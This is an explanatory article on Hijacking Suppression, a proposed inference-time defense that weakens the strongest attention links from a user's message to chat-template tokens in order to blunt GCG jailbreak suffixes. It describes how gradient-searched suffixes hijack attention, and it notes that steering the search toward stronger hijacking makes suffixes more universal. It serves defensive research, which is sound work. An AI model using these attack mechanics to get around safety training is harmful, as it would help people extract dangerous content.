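# Hijacking Suppression: Matan Ben-Tov's proposal to weaken jailbreak suffixes at inference time

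## How a jailbreak suffix takes over the last tokens before the reply

Hijacking Suppression is a proposed defense for chat models, the language models that answer a user's messages in conversation. It targets one family of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. In this family the attacker takes a harmful request and appends a string of gibberish that a computer search has tuned for the purpose. The defense involves no retraining. It acts while the model processes the prompt, turning down the strongest signals that run from the user's text to the last few tokens before the reply. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which these models read and write.)

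Matan Ben-Tov, a PhD candidate, proposed Hijacking Suppression in June 2025 with Mor Geva and Mahmood Sharif of Tel Aviv University. Their paper, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), is mainly a study of why gibberish jailbreak suffixes work, and the defense is based on that explanation. They revised the paper in December 2025, and *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* published the revised version. The experiments and figures below come from the June 2025 text.

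### Suffixes found by search

After its first round of training, a language model can continue almost any text, including harmful text. Developers then train it further, on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it helps with ordinary requests and refuses dangerous ones. This safety training makes refusal likely but doesn't remove what the model learned earlier, so the right prompt can still draw out harmful text. Early jailbreakers found such prompts by hand, using role-play scenarios and invented excuses. This took ingenuity, and developers could patch each trick once it became known.

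In 2023 Zou and colleagues automated jailbreaking with a search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It starts with a short string of filler after a harmful request. It uses the model's gradients, which are also used in training, to estimate which token swaps in the filler would make the model more likely to comply. It tries a batch of promising swaps, keeps the best one, and repeats. After many rounds the string usually looks like nonsense to a person. It is called an adversarial suffix, which means a short string found by automated search that makes a model comply when appended to a harmful request.

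The search for suffixes needs access to a model's weights, but suffixes found on open models also worked on popular commercial ones. This is why the GDELT Project, in *What Universal Automated Adversarial LLM Attacks Tell Us*, described an "effectively infinite supply" of jailbreak strings.

An attacker can run the GCG search on a single harmful request and then try the resulting suffix on hundreds of others. Some suffixes work on a large share of those requests, while others work on little beyond the original. Ben-Tov and colleagues call the share of harmful requests on which a suffix succeeds its universality. The same procedure produced all the suffixes, so GCG doesn't obviously explain why their universality varies.

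### What sits between the message and the reply

A chat model receives the user's message as part of one continuous sequence of tokens. An attacked prompt starts with a marker that opens the user's turn, followed by the harmful request and then the suffix. The chat system then adds a few formatting tokens, called the final template tokens, which close the user's turn and open the model's. The reply begins directly after them.

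The final template tokens are the same in every conversation, so by themselves they carry no information about what the user asked. They matter because the model generates the first token of its reply from its internal state at the last template token. By then, that state has to reflect how the model has processed the request, including whether to refuse it.

Information from the user's message can reach the template tokens only through attention. The model keeps a representation of each token, a long list of numbers that its layers update in turn. Each layer consists mainly of a feed-forward network (MLP), which processes each token separately, and attention, which lets a token draw on the representations of other tokens. Attention has several heads working in parallel, and each head assigns an attention score between 0 and 1 to every token it could draw on. If no head in any layer let the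 template tokens draw on the user's message, the reply would begin as though the message were blank.

In a chat model, a token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so a suffix that comes after the request cannot change how the model represented the request. The suffix can influence the reply through the final template tokens, or the reply's tokens can draw on it directly.

### Cutting the route, and transplanting it

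Ben-Tov and colleagues tested how much the first of these ways matters, using 1,000 successful jailbreaks on Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google. They prevented the final template tokens from drawing on the suffix and left the rest of the prompt as it was. Nearly all of the jailbreaks then failed, even though the reply's tokens could still draw on the suffix directly.

The template tokens still matter after the reply has begun, because its later tokens keep drawing on them. Ben-Tov and his coauthors tested this by starting the reply for the model with compliant text and then blocking the same route. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the jailbreaks still failed. The effect was weaker than in the first test, however, so a good part of what the suffix does is probably to secure a compliant opening. The first word of the reply comes straight from the last template token, and models that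 begin by agreeing tend to carry on.

Any test of this kind has a weakness. All 1,000 attacks had succeeded to begin with, so an intervention could only lower the number of successes, and it may do so just by impairing the model generally. The third experiment runs in the opposite direction, and general impairment is a much harder way to explain its result. The researchers assembled 300 pairs, each matching a failed attack with a successful one. They recorded the attention outputs at the final template tokens during the successful attack (the attention output is what a layer's attention adds to a token, all heads together) and copied them into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Random damage is very unlikely to turn a refusal into a competent harmful answer. Most of the successful suffix's effect on the model was therefore present in the attention outputs of a few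 formatting tokens.

The blocking test shows that this route is close to necessary for these attacks, and the copying test shows that the information it carries is usually enough for them to succeed. The paper calls the mechanism shallow because it acts at the end of the prompt, just before the model starts to write.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, a 2026 study, looked at where the harmful signal originates. It traced GCG attacks through four classifiers of the BERT family, which are small models that label text instead of writing it and can serve as safety filters. The signal formed in early MLP layers at the suffix's own positions, in a sparse set of neurons that independent GCG runs kept converging on. Attention carried it to other positions only afterwards. BERT models read in both directions and write no reply,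 so the details may not carry over to chat models. The result still fits the Gemma2 experiments, which identify the route the signal takes but not how it forms. How it forms may matter little for a defense that can block the route.

### Measuring who contributes what

Ben-Tov and colleagues needed a way to measure how strongly a suffix uses a route compared with ordinary text, because blocking the route shows only that it matters.

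They built it from the smallest unit of attention, the contribution of one earlier token to one later token through one head. Take a head $h$ in layer $\ell$, a later token $i$ and an earlier token $j$. The transformed vector is

$$v_{j \to i}^{(\ell,h)} = A_{ij}^{(\ell,h)} \, x_j^{(\ell)} \, W_{VO}^{(\ell,h)}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the attention score, a single number, and $x_j$ is the earlier token's representation as it enters the layer's attention. $W_{VO}$ is the head's value-output matrix, whose fixed weights determine which parts of the representation the head passes on and in what form. The attention output at $i$ is the sum of the transformed vectors from all heads and all tokens that $i$ can attend to.

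Attention scores alone can be misleading. A head may give a token a score near 1 and still add almost nothing if the matrix turns that token's representation into a very short vector. A token with a modest score can contribute more if its transformed representation is large. The transformed vector reflects both the score and the size of the representation.

The dominance score then asks how much of the attention output came from a given stretch of the prompt, such as the request or the suffix. Let $o$ be the attention output at the last template token in some layer, and $v_S$ the sum of all transformed vectors that reach it from stretch $S$. Then

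$$D(S) = \frac{v_S \cdot o}{\lVert o \rVert^2}$$

The dominance of a stretch of tokens is the dot product of its summed vectors with the total output, divided by the output's squared length. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the total output is (5, 0), the suffix contributed (4, 2) and everything else contributed (1, −2). The suffix's dominance is 4 × 5 / 25 = 0.8, and that of everything else is 0.2. The second components, 2 and −2, cancel in the output and don't affect either score.

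The scores of all stretches add up to 1, so they can be read roughly as shares, though a stretch whose contribution opposes the total gets a negative score, and another can then exceed 1. The measure also assigns each contribution to a token's position rather than to the words the information came from. By the middle layers, a suffix token has already taken in information from the request before it, and anything it then passes on counts toward the suffix.

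By this measure, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of any of the five other kinds of suffix tested, which included handmade jailbreaks. At the same time, the contribution of the harmful request nearly vanished. The paper calls this combination hijacking, meaning that the suffix has a far higher dominance score than the rest of the prompt and the state at the last template token reflects the gibberish suffix much more than the request.

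The second half of the finding probably matters as much as the first, because a model can hardly refuse a request for being harmful if little information about the request reaches the place where the refusal would start. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026), which analyzed models' internal activations under many types of jailbreak, found that effective ones noticeably weaken the model's internal representation of the prompt as harmful. Hijacking would be one way to produce this effect.

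*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a later paper also from 2026, reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Certain tokens, such as punctuation and the marker at the start of a text, attract far more attention from later tokens than their content would warrant, and researchers call them attention sinks. Tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become sinks too, which helps the attack succeed. Amplifying their influence raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it cut attack success by up to 84%.

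### Do stronger hijackers work on more requests?

If suffixes succeed by hijacking, those that hijack most strongly should succeed on the most requests. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this by calculating Spearman's rank correlation between the suffixes' hijacking strength and their universality. This correlation is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma2, with a 95% interval from 0.47 to 0.62. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, it was 0.62 across 100 suffixes, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.74.

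These correlations are respectable for internal measurements on a neural network, and a similar result on a second model from another company strengthens the finding, but they are still moderate. An independent blog post on the paper, *Literature Review*, points out that a correlation of 0.55 explains only about 30% of the variance (0.55 squared). Because this is a Spearman correlation, that strictly means variance in the ranks. The Qwen figure gives 38%. Either way, more than half of the differences in universality come from something other than hijacking strength at that layer, and choosing suffixes by their dominance score alone would often give poor results.

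Part of the remainder may depend on what a suffix does once it has taken over. The dominance score measures how much of the output comes from the suffix, but not the content of that contribution. Two suffixes could have equal dominance while one pushes the model toward compliance and the other toward confusion. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026) found several properties that correlate with how well suffixes transfer, including how strongly a suffix pushes the model away from its refusal direction (an internal pattern of activity associated with refusing) and how far it shifts the model in directions unrelated to refusal. The similarity in meaning between two requests was only weakly related to success.

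The correlation also doesn't show that dominance causes universality, since a search that happened to go well might produce a suffix with both properties. Better evidence comes from steering the search toward stronger hijacking, which made the suffixes more universal, by a factor that ranged from 1.1 to 5, without extra computation. This gives attackers a way to improve their suffixes, but it is also the best evidence that hijacking contributes to universality. Why a takeover of the template tokens should carry over from one harmful request to the next remains unexplained, a gap criticized in the same *Literature Review* post.

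The defense does not depend on the correlation between how strongly a suffix hijacks the model and how universal it is. That correlation compares different suffixes, but a defender needs to know whether a given attack will fail when its influence on the template tokens is reduced. The blocking experiment comes close to testing this. It keeps the request and the suffix the same and blocks one route inside the model, and the attack fails. Blocking that route would have been just as good an idea if all suffixes had hijacked equally strongly and the correlation had been zero.

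The experiment is not yet a usable defense because it blocked the route completely and relied on knowing exactly which tokens belonged to the suffix. A defender has only the user's message, with nothing to mark where an honest request ends and an attack begins, and cutting off the whole message would make the model useless. But if a suffix works by sending unusually strong signals to the template tokens, a defender can look for the strongest signals from anywhere in the message and weaken those.

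## How Hijacking Suppression changes the model's attention

Hijacking Suppression finds and weakens these strong signals. It first collects all the transformed vectors that run from the user's message to the final template tokens, in every layer and head. It then ranks them by attention score and selects the top 1%. Finally, it multiplies each selected vector by a factor β, which Ben-Tov and colleagues set to 0.1, so each one adds a tenth of what it would have added to the template token.

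The candidates come from the whole message, so a provider can run Hijacking Suppression on any message without first checking for a suffix or locating it. If a suffix is present and sends unusually strong signals, its vectors should make up much of the top 1%.

The candidates exclude special tokens, such as the marker that opens a text. This probably matters a good deal, because the opening marker is a common attention sink. If it were included, it would take many of the top places in the ranking, and shrinking its vectors would do little against a suffix. Punctuation is another common sink, but it remains a candidate if the user typed it.

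### 312 connections out of 31,200

An example gives a sense of scale. *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report by the Gemma Team at Google DeepMind, lists 26 layers and 8 attention heads per layer for the 2B model. Suppose the user's message has 30 tokens, made up of a 10-token request and a 20-token suffix (the length Ben-Tov and his coauthors used). Gemma's template then puts 5 tokens between the message and the reply: a marker that ends the user's turn, a marker that starts the model's turn, the word "model" and two line breaks. Every message token has one transformed vector to every template token in each head of each layer, so the number of candidates is

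$$26 \times 8 \times 30 \times 5 = 31{,}200$$

and the top 1% is 312 of them. (The heads in this model share some of their weights in pairs, but each computes its own attention scores, so all eight count.)

The suffix accounts for 20,800 of the candidate vectors. The blocking experiment removed all of them, whereas Hijacking Suppression leaves at least 20,488 unchanged. The method is based on the assumption that a few hundred very strong vectors produce most of the suffix's effect.

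*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* doesn't specify whether the top 1% is chosen within each layer or across the whole network. In the example, ranking each layer separately would shrink 12 of 1,200 vectors in each of the 26 layers, including layers where nothing unusual happens. A single ranking would shrink the 312 strongest vectors wherever they are, perhaps mostly in a handful of layers. The paper describes the top 1% as coming from the whole set of candidates, which fits a single ranking better but doesn't settle the question. Anyone reproducing the results would need to check the researchers' code.

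Whether the defense uses a single ranking across all layers or a separate ranking for each layer affects how a provider would run it. A model computes its layers in order, so at layer 3 it does not yet have the layer 20 scores that a single ranking would need. A single ranking would therefore seem to require one pass to collect the scores and another to apply the cuts. The second pass should take little compute, because message tokens cannot draw on the template tokens that follow them. Their representations stay the same, so the model would have to reprocess only the five template tokens. But cuts in early layers would also change the template tokens, and therefore the scores in later layers, so the ranking from the first pass would be slightly out of date. A separate ranking for each layer avoids both the second pass and the outdated ranking.

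### Where the removed attention goes

In the notation used above for transformed vectors, the third step is

$$v'^{(\ell,h)}_{j \to i} = \beta \, v^{(\ell,h)}_{j \to i}, \qquad \beta = 0.1$$

for each selected vector (the paper writes this as Y′ = βY). The attention score is one factor of the vector, so multiplying the whole vector by β gives the same result as multiplying only the score. An implementation can change one number per connection and doesn't have to touch the vector itself, which in Gemma2-2B has 2,304 entries.

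A head first computes a raw match value for each token it can draw on, and the softmax function turns these values into positive attention scores that add up to 1. Hijacking Suppression lowers a score after the softmax, so the other tokens' scores don't rise to make up for it, as they would if a defender lowered the raw value. For example, if a head has scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on three tokens and the first is in the top 1%, the scores become 0.05, 0.3 and 0.2. They now add up to 0.55, and the head contributes less overall.

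In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) proposed Attention Sharpening, a defense that works inside the softmax. It divides the raw values by a temperature below 1, which exaggerates the differences between them, and keeps the total attention on the prompt constant. At a temperature of 0.5, the same three scores become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. This strengthens the strongest connection, which Hijacking Suppression weakens. Hu and colleagues argue that sharpening can help whether attention concentrates on the harmful request, which makes the model more likely to refuse, or on the jailbreak text, which may make the model lose track of the request and fail to give a useful harmful answer.

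Hijacking Suppression can raise the request's share of the attention output, but it doesn't directly restore the attention that an attack has taken from the request. Hu and colleagues measured the last prompt token's attention to the harmful request as a fraction of its attention to that request alone in the prompt. On Gemma2-9B, the median across heads fell from about 0.8 at the start of a GCG search to about 0.3 at the end. In any one layer, Hijacking Suppression leaves the request's attention scores as low as the suffix made them, and may lower a few further.

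A made-up one-dimensional example shows by how much. Suppose the suffix contributes 3.0 to the attention output at the last template token, the request 0.5 and the rest of the prompt 0.5. The total is 4.0, so the suffix has 75% of the dominance and the request 12.5%. If the defense divides the suffix's entire contribution by ten, to 0.3, the total falls to 1.3. The suffix's share drops to 23%, and the request's rises to 38% although its contribution is still 0.5. The shares for other values of β are as follows.

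| β | Suffix | Request | Rest of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defense) | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 37.5% | 31% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 38% | 38% |
| 0 (full removal) | 0% | 50% | 50% |

This is a best case, because it assumes the top 1% contains everything the suffix contributes. If the selected vectors carried only 2.0 of the suffix's 3.0, the suffix would keep 1.2 out of a new total of 2.2, or 55% of the dominance, against 23% for the request. How well the defense works therefore depends at least as much on the ranking as on β.

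The effect of the change in shares depends on the model's design. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each attention layer to a standard size before adding it to the token's representation, and Hijacking Suppression acts before this rescaling. An output of 1.3 therefore ends up about as large as an output of 4.0 would, and the request's 0.5 counts for roughly three times as much as before. Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, the other two model families in the experiments, have no such step directly after attention. In these models, the output stays smaller, so the template token keeps more of its existing representation.

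In both designs, the template token enters the next layer with a different representation, and the heads there compute new attention scores from it. The request may regain some attention at that point, although the defense never assigns it any. The effect also lasts into the reply, because later tokens attend to the altered template tokens. Hijacking Suppression doesn't stop those later tokens from attending directly to the suffix, but in the blocking experiment that direct attention alone was rarely enough for the jailbreak to succeed.

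### Why attention scores, 1% and 0.1

Ben-Tov and colleagues give two reasons for ranking by attention score. The score directly scales the transformed vector, so a high score can make a token's contribution large. The scores also track the behavior the defense is meant to stop, since suffixes whose top 1% of attention scores were higher tended to be more universal. The experiment that steered the suffix search toward stronger hijacking adds some support because it used attention scores as a proxy for hijacking. The model already computes the scores, so ranking by them needs almost no extra computation.

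Using attention scores here is still a little odd, because the same paper introduces a dominance score that accounts for more than attention. A connection with a modest attention score can contribute more than one with a high score, yet it ranks lower. The ranking also favors heads that concentrate on a single token. A head that spreads 0.9 of its attention evenly over a 20-token suffix gives each token only 0.045. Those connections may all fall outside the top 1%, even though the head's output comes almost entirely from the suffix.

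The researchers chose the attention score for its simplicity and expect that other rankings could better separate the vectors jailbreaks rely on from those ordinary answers rely on. Ranking vectors by their contribution to dominance is an obvious option, but it would take more computation. Another is to rank them by how their direction relates to refusal, which neither the attention score nor the dominance score measures. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* traced the effect of suffix tokens that become sinks to changes along the model's refusal direction, which build up from layer to layer and weaken the signal to refuse. A ranking based on that direction could leave intact the strong connections unrelated to refusal, whose loss would most harm responses to harmless prompts.

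The 1% selection is a compromise between catching most of the hijacking to stop attacks and letting ordinary information through to keep the model useful.

The researchers found that β values of 0.2 or less balanced robustness against usefulness, and noted that further tuning might improve the results. The invented example suggests why a mild reduction would not be enough. At β = 0.5, the suffix still contributes three times as much as the request, and it falls below the request only when β is under about 0.17. The crossover point will be different for a real prompt, but a suffix that initially contributes much more than the request will still need a large reduction.

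The revised paper seems to keep these settings. Promptfoo's *Universal Suffix Attention Hijack*, an entry in a database of language-model vulnerabilities, gives the same 1% and 0.1, and it lists two Qwen2.5 models, of 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, that were not tested in the June 2025 version.

### The same cut in harmless prompts

Hijacking Suppression doesn't check whether a prompt looks like an attack. A harmless 30-token question to Gemma2-2B loses nine-tenths of its 312 strongest connections, just as an attacked prompt does. This can make the model's answer worse when an attention head is concentrating on a word that the answer depends on.

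The loss is probably modest on typical prompts. Many of the highest scores may belong to punctuation and other sinks that contribute little. Several heads often carry overlapping information, so the template token can get from one head what it no longer gets from another. Unlike GCG suffixes, ordinary prompts also don't depend on an extreme concentration of influence. But a model could still lose a detail that only one or two heads pass on.

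Long messages may be a harder case, because shrinking a fixed 1% of the vectors is probably a much stronger intervention on a long document than on a short question. The number of selected vectors grows with the length of the message, while the number of heads and template tokens stays the same. Gemma2-2B has 1,040 combinations of a layer, a head and a template token. With 30 message tokens, the defense shrinks an average of 0.3 vectors per combination, so most combinations are unaffected. With 3,000 message tokens, it shrinks 31,200 vectors, or 30 per combination. Heads tend to concentrate their attention on a few tokens, so those 30 vectors could include most of what a head takes from the message.

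A defender could replace the percentage with a fixed cutoff and shrink only the scores above it. Many harmless prompts would then pass through unchanged, but the defender would have to find a suitable cutoff for each model.

### What a provider needs

Hijacking Suppression mainly requires access to the model's internals while it runs. The software has to read the attention scores at the template tokens and change some of them before the layer finishes. This can take some engineering, because fast attention routines such as FlashAttention never store the full table of scores. A provider would probably compute the few rows for the template tokens separately and use the fast routine for the rest of the prompt.

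Hijacking Suppression doesn't require the provider to train the model further, collect examples of attacks or run a second model to screen messages. The provider does need to know which tokens belong to the chat template and which to the user, but the system that assembles the prompt already has that information. The model must also have had safety training, because Hijacking Suppression doesn't produce refusals itself and can only help the request reach the place where a trained refusal would start.

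A company that serves a model over the internet could add the defense without its users doing anything. Customers who reach the model only through a programming interface couldn't add it themselves, because such interfaces don't let them edit attention scores. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and wants harmful answers can leave the defense out, because it changes the software that runs the model and not the weights.

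## How far attacks fell and what it cost in usefulness

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested Hijacking Suppression on Gemma2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each model they put together 1,500 harmful requests with GCG suffixes attached, then compared the model's answers with and without the defense. They chose 900 prompts that had succeeded against the undefended model, 300 that had failed and 300 that were borderline.

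The StrongREJECT classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful it was and how useful it would be to the attacker. An attack counted as successful if its answer scored 0.65 or more. The attack success rate, the share of prompts that reached this threshold, fell sharply on all three models.

| Model | Attack success without the defense | Attack success with the defense | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
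| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | about 6.4 times |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | about 3.7 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | about 2.5 times |

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* says in its text that attack success fell by a factor of 2.5 to 10, but no reduction in its table exceeds 6.4 times. All three results support the abstract's more cautious claim of "at least halving the attack's success".

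### A success rate fixed in advance

The researchers set the 60% rate by their choice of prompts, so it doesn't estimate how often GCG suffixes work on these models. The relative fall is more informative. On Gemma2-2B, about 140 of the 1,500 prompts still succeeded with the defense. Even if all 140 were among the 900 that originally succeeded, the defense stopped the other 760, or 84%. The same calculation gives at least 73% for Qwen and 60% for Llama.

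The true shares could be a little higher, because some of the remaining successes may be prompts that had failed before. Weakening strong connections could in principle help an attack, for instance if the model had refused because a head was attending strongly to a dangerous word. Including the 600 failed and borderline prompts makes the test fairer, since any that turn into successes count against the defense.

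These shares apply to another attack only if its successes are as easy to stop as those in the test. If so, a suffix that worked on 10% of requests against Gemma2-2B would work on only 1.6% once 84% of its successes were stopped. But a suffix that barely works may fail after a slight cut, while a very strong one may survive a tenfold cut. On the other hand, more universal suffixes tend to have higher attention scores, so the top 1% should include more of their influence. Separate results for weak and strong suffixes would show which effect is larger. This matters because attackers would presumably reuse their best suffixes.

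The suffixes also came from searches against undefended models, so the results describe an attacker who doesn't know about the defense.

### What counts as a stopped attack

A fixed threshold can make a small change look like a large one. An answer whose score falls from 0.66 to 0.64 counts as a stopped attack, although it is hardly any safer. The share of outright refusals and the average score before and after would better show how much the answers changed. A provider would much rather have a clear refusal than a harmful answer that is slightly too vague to count as a successful attack.

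StrongREJECT is nevertheless a sensible choice of grader. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared eight attacks on three open-weight models under three evaluation procedures. Attacks that used low-resource languages (those with little training data) had an average success rate of 96.0% under keyword matching, but 2.7% when a Qwen3 model graded the answers by StrongREJECT's instructions. Keyword matching typically looks for stock phrases of refusal, so it can count a confused or useless answer as a success. A grader that checks whether the answer would help the attacker avoids this mistake.

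Under the stricter grading, an attack can fail because the model refuses or because it gives a muddled answer. Both lower the attack success rate, but only refusal fits the explanation that Hijacking Suppression lets the harmful request reach the place where a refusal would start.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that repeated sampling can produce unsafe answers after a model has refused. Chat services commonly pick each token with some randomness, so an attacker who resends the same prompt may get a different reply, and can also try another suffix. If each attempt against defended Gemma2-2B had an independent 9.3% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 62% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt in the undefended test. Against Llama, at 23.7% per attempt, four attempts would give a 66% chance.

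Real attempts are not independent. The remaining successes may all involve a few suffixes or a few easily answered requests, in which case repeated attempts would help an attacker less. Still, if even a tenth of attacks work, the defense mainly raises the number of attempts an attacker needs. That helps a provider who can limit or ban accounts after several suspicious messages much more than one who can't.

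### Why the models differ

The gaps between the three models are too large to be due to chance. If the 1,500 prompts were independent, the margin of error on each rate would be about two percentage points. Many prompts share a suffix or a request, so the actual margin is somewhat larger, but probably not large enough to explain the 14-point gap between Gemma and Llama.

Size doesn't explain the order, since the smallest model, Qwen, is in the middle. Gemma 2's rescaling step after attention might explain it, because that step enlarges what remains of the request's contribution and the other two models lack it. The settings may also suit Gemma best, since the researchers used that model for much of their close analysis. Three models are too few to separate these explanations.

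The tested models are also small. Promptfoo's entry lists two more Qwen2.5 models but gives no results for Hijacking Suppression on them. The 32-billion-parameter one would be the more interesting test, because it is four times the size of Llama-3.1-8B and has many more attention heads that could carry the same information by another route.

### The loss on ordinary tasks

A defense could stop every jailbreak by making the model incoherent, so the fall in attack success means little without a measure of usefulness. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured usefulness with two standard benchmarks, AlpacaEval and MMLU. AlpacaEval consists of 805 instructions of the kind users write. A second language model compares each of the tested model's answers with one from a fixed reference model, and the win rate is the share of the tested model's answers that it picks as better. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam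 of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and physics.

The AlpacaEval win rate fell by 2.2 percentage points on Gemma, 0.9 on Qwen and 1.6 on Llama. MMLU accuracy fell by 1.0 points on Gemma, about 0.7 on Qwen and 0.6 on Llama. Gemma, where the defense stopped the most attacks, also lost the most on both benchmarks, as one would expect if the intervention affects that model more strongly.

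The drops in win rate could be noise. A win rate from 805 comparisons has a standard error of up to 1.8 points. The Qwen and Llama drops are within one standard error, and the Gemma drop is only slightly outside it. The MMLU comparison is more precise because each model answered the same questions with and without the defense, so only questions where the result changed add noise. If 5% of the results changed, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.2 points, compared with about 0.4 for a single MMLU score, and even Llama's 0.6-point drop would be unlikely to be due to chance.

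All six scores also fell. If the defense had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all six would fall once in 64 times (a little more often in practice, because two scores from the same model aren't fully independent). The loss in usefulness is therefore probably real, but small on these benchmarks.

The defense stopped at least 60% of the successful attacks on every model, while the models kept nearly all of their accuracy on MMLU, so general damage is an unlikely explanation for the fall in attack success. A model too impaired to write a competent harmful answer would normally write worse harmless ones too, which would lower its AlpacaEval score.

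The researchers also used ROUGE-L to measure how much the defense changed the wording of the answers. ROUGE-L scores two texts by the longest series of words they share in the same order, not necessarily side by side, relative to the length of the texts. Identical texts score 1. Answers with and without the defense scored 0.55 to 0.70 when compared.

ROUGE-L can make a small change look big because it is sensitive to harmless rewording. "Paris is the capital of France" and "The capital of France is Paris" share a sequence of four words out of six, so they score 0.67. It can also miss a serious error. Adding "not" to the first sentence reverses its meaning, but the score is still 0.92. A language model chooses each word based on the ones before it, so one different word early in an answer can change the wording of everything after it. The overlap scores show that suppression regularly changes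 what the model writes on harmless prompts, but they don't measure whether the new answers are worse. AlpacaEval does measure quality, and the difference there was slight.

### Costs that these benchmarks can miss

The researchers did not test long documents, conversations of many turns or code. AlpacaEval instructions and MMLU questions are mostly short, so they can't show whether a fixed 1% does more damage to long messages. The effects could also build up over a long conversation, because later turns draw on the altered template tokens from earlier ones. Code is a concern because a function that misses one requirement fails its tests, while a chat answer may still be good without a minor detail of the request.

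The most important omission may be wrongful refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. The defense could make these refusals more common if it weakens the connection to "process", because the model may then treat the question as one about killing, or less common if it weakens the connection to "kill".

Results for another defense suggest that MMLU would not reveal an increase in wrongful refusals. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defense that learns from a few dozen example prompts which attention heads to turn up or down, and by how much. On 250 harmless prompts with dangerous-looking content, Llama-3.1's rate of wrongful refusals rose from 7.6% to 13.2% when the defense was trained on 30 examples, and to 14.0% with 120. MMLU accuracy didn't fall in either case.

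Testing on ordinary instructions also revealed little of the rise in wrongful refusals. With 120 training examples, the share of 500 such instructions that the same Llama model accepted fell only from 99.4% to 97.8%. AlpacaEval consists mostly of ordinary instructions too, so it would probably understate a rise in wrongful refusals.

ASGuard, an older defense that also rescales attention heads, was a more extreme case. Obidov and colleagues ran it for comparison on OpenChat-3.5 with 120 training examples, and it raised wrongful refusals from 4.0% to 35.6%, while MMLU accuracy went from 63.5% to 63.8%. By contrast, DDPO, which adds a learned input to a single layer, barely changed wrongful refusals on Llama-3.1 with 30 examples (7.6% to 8.8%) but cut MMLU accuracy from 53.1% to 42.7%.

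Hijacking Suppression may well cause fewer wrongful refusals than AttentionSwitch and ASGuard. Those defenses are trained on harmful and harmless prompts, and such training can teach a model to refuse too readily. Hijacking Suppression requires no training and only weakens existing connections. But the examples show that a 1-point drop on MMLU doesn't rule out a much larger rise in wrongful refusals, so a provider would want to measure them before turning the defense on for everyone. The test needs only a few hundred prompts.

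### Support from research on attention sinks

Promptfoo lists no independent reproduction of the paper's findings. The closest thing to outside support is *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, which weakened and strengthened the sinks in adversarial suffixes, with results that held for several models and several methods of making suffixes. The range of methods matters more here, because Ben-Tov and his coauthors tested their defense only on GCG suffixes. If suffixes from other methods also depend on a few tokens with very high attention, a defense that targets high attention should have some effect on them too.

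In the best case, strengthening the sinks nearly quadrupled attack success, an increase that general impairment of the model could hardly explain. Weakening the sinks reduced attack success. Together, these results are strong evidence that unusually high attention to the suffix helps cause the jailbreak.

In a separate study, weakening the sinks cut attack success by up to 84%. The similarity to the relative fall on Gemma2-2B is probably a coincidence, because that study used different prompts and a different intervention. Since 84% was its largest reduction, it should be compared with Gemma's result, the best of the three, rather than with the 60% on Llama. The figure covers only attack success, so it doesn't show how much a defense reduces usefulness.

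Weakening a sink in the suffix can affect every later token, including the rest of the suffix and the reply, whereas Hijacking Suppression acts only on connections to the final template tokens. A provider would also need to know where the suffix is to weaken its sinks, which Hijacking Suppression doesn't require. The sink study makes it more plausible that a suffix's strongest connections are worth cutting, but it doesn't test how well ranking by attention score finds those connections in a message that might contain no attack.

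## Other defenses, and attackers who know of this one

The June 2025 text compares Hijacking Suppression only with the undefended model. It also doesn't test adaptive attacks, which are designed or optimized against the defended model by someone who knows how the defense works. The revision probably doesn't add an adaptive attack or a comparison with another defense. Promptfoo's entry, which lists models that appear only in the revision, describes a second defense from the paper but neither of these tests. A short catalogue entry could easily leave them out, though.

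Success rates from separate papers aren't directly comparable because the prompts, models and graders differ, and the researchers chose the 60% starting rate in the Hijacking Suppression test. It is more useful to compare how the defenses work, what their trade-offs are and where they fail.

### Rejecting gibberish

GCG suffixes look like nonsense, and the cheapest defense takes advantage of that. A perplexity filter measures how improbable a text is and rejects a message that scores too high. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, built one from nothing more than counts of neighboring tokens in a trillion tokens of ordinary text and code. For a stretch of eight tokens, the perplexity is

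$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left( \prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})} \right)^{1/7}$$

where $P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})$ is how often the token $w_n$ follows the token before it in that collection. The cutoff is 38,276. A stretch fails if its tokens had, on (geometric) average, less than about a 1 in 38,000 chance of following their predecessors. Boreiko and his coauthors chose the cutoff so that 99.9% of normal text would pass.

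The filter is a table lookup. It needs no GPU memory and no access to the model's internals, and it reduced the success of ordinary GCG attacks to practically zero.

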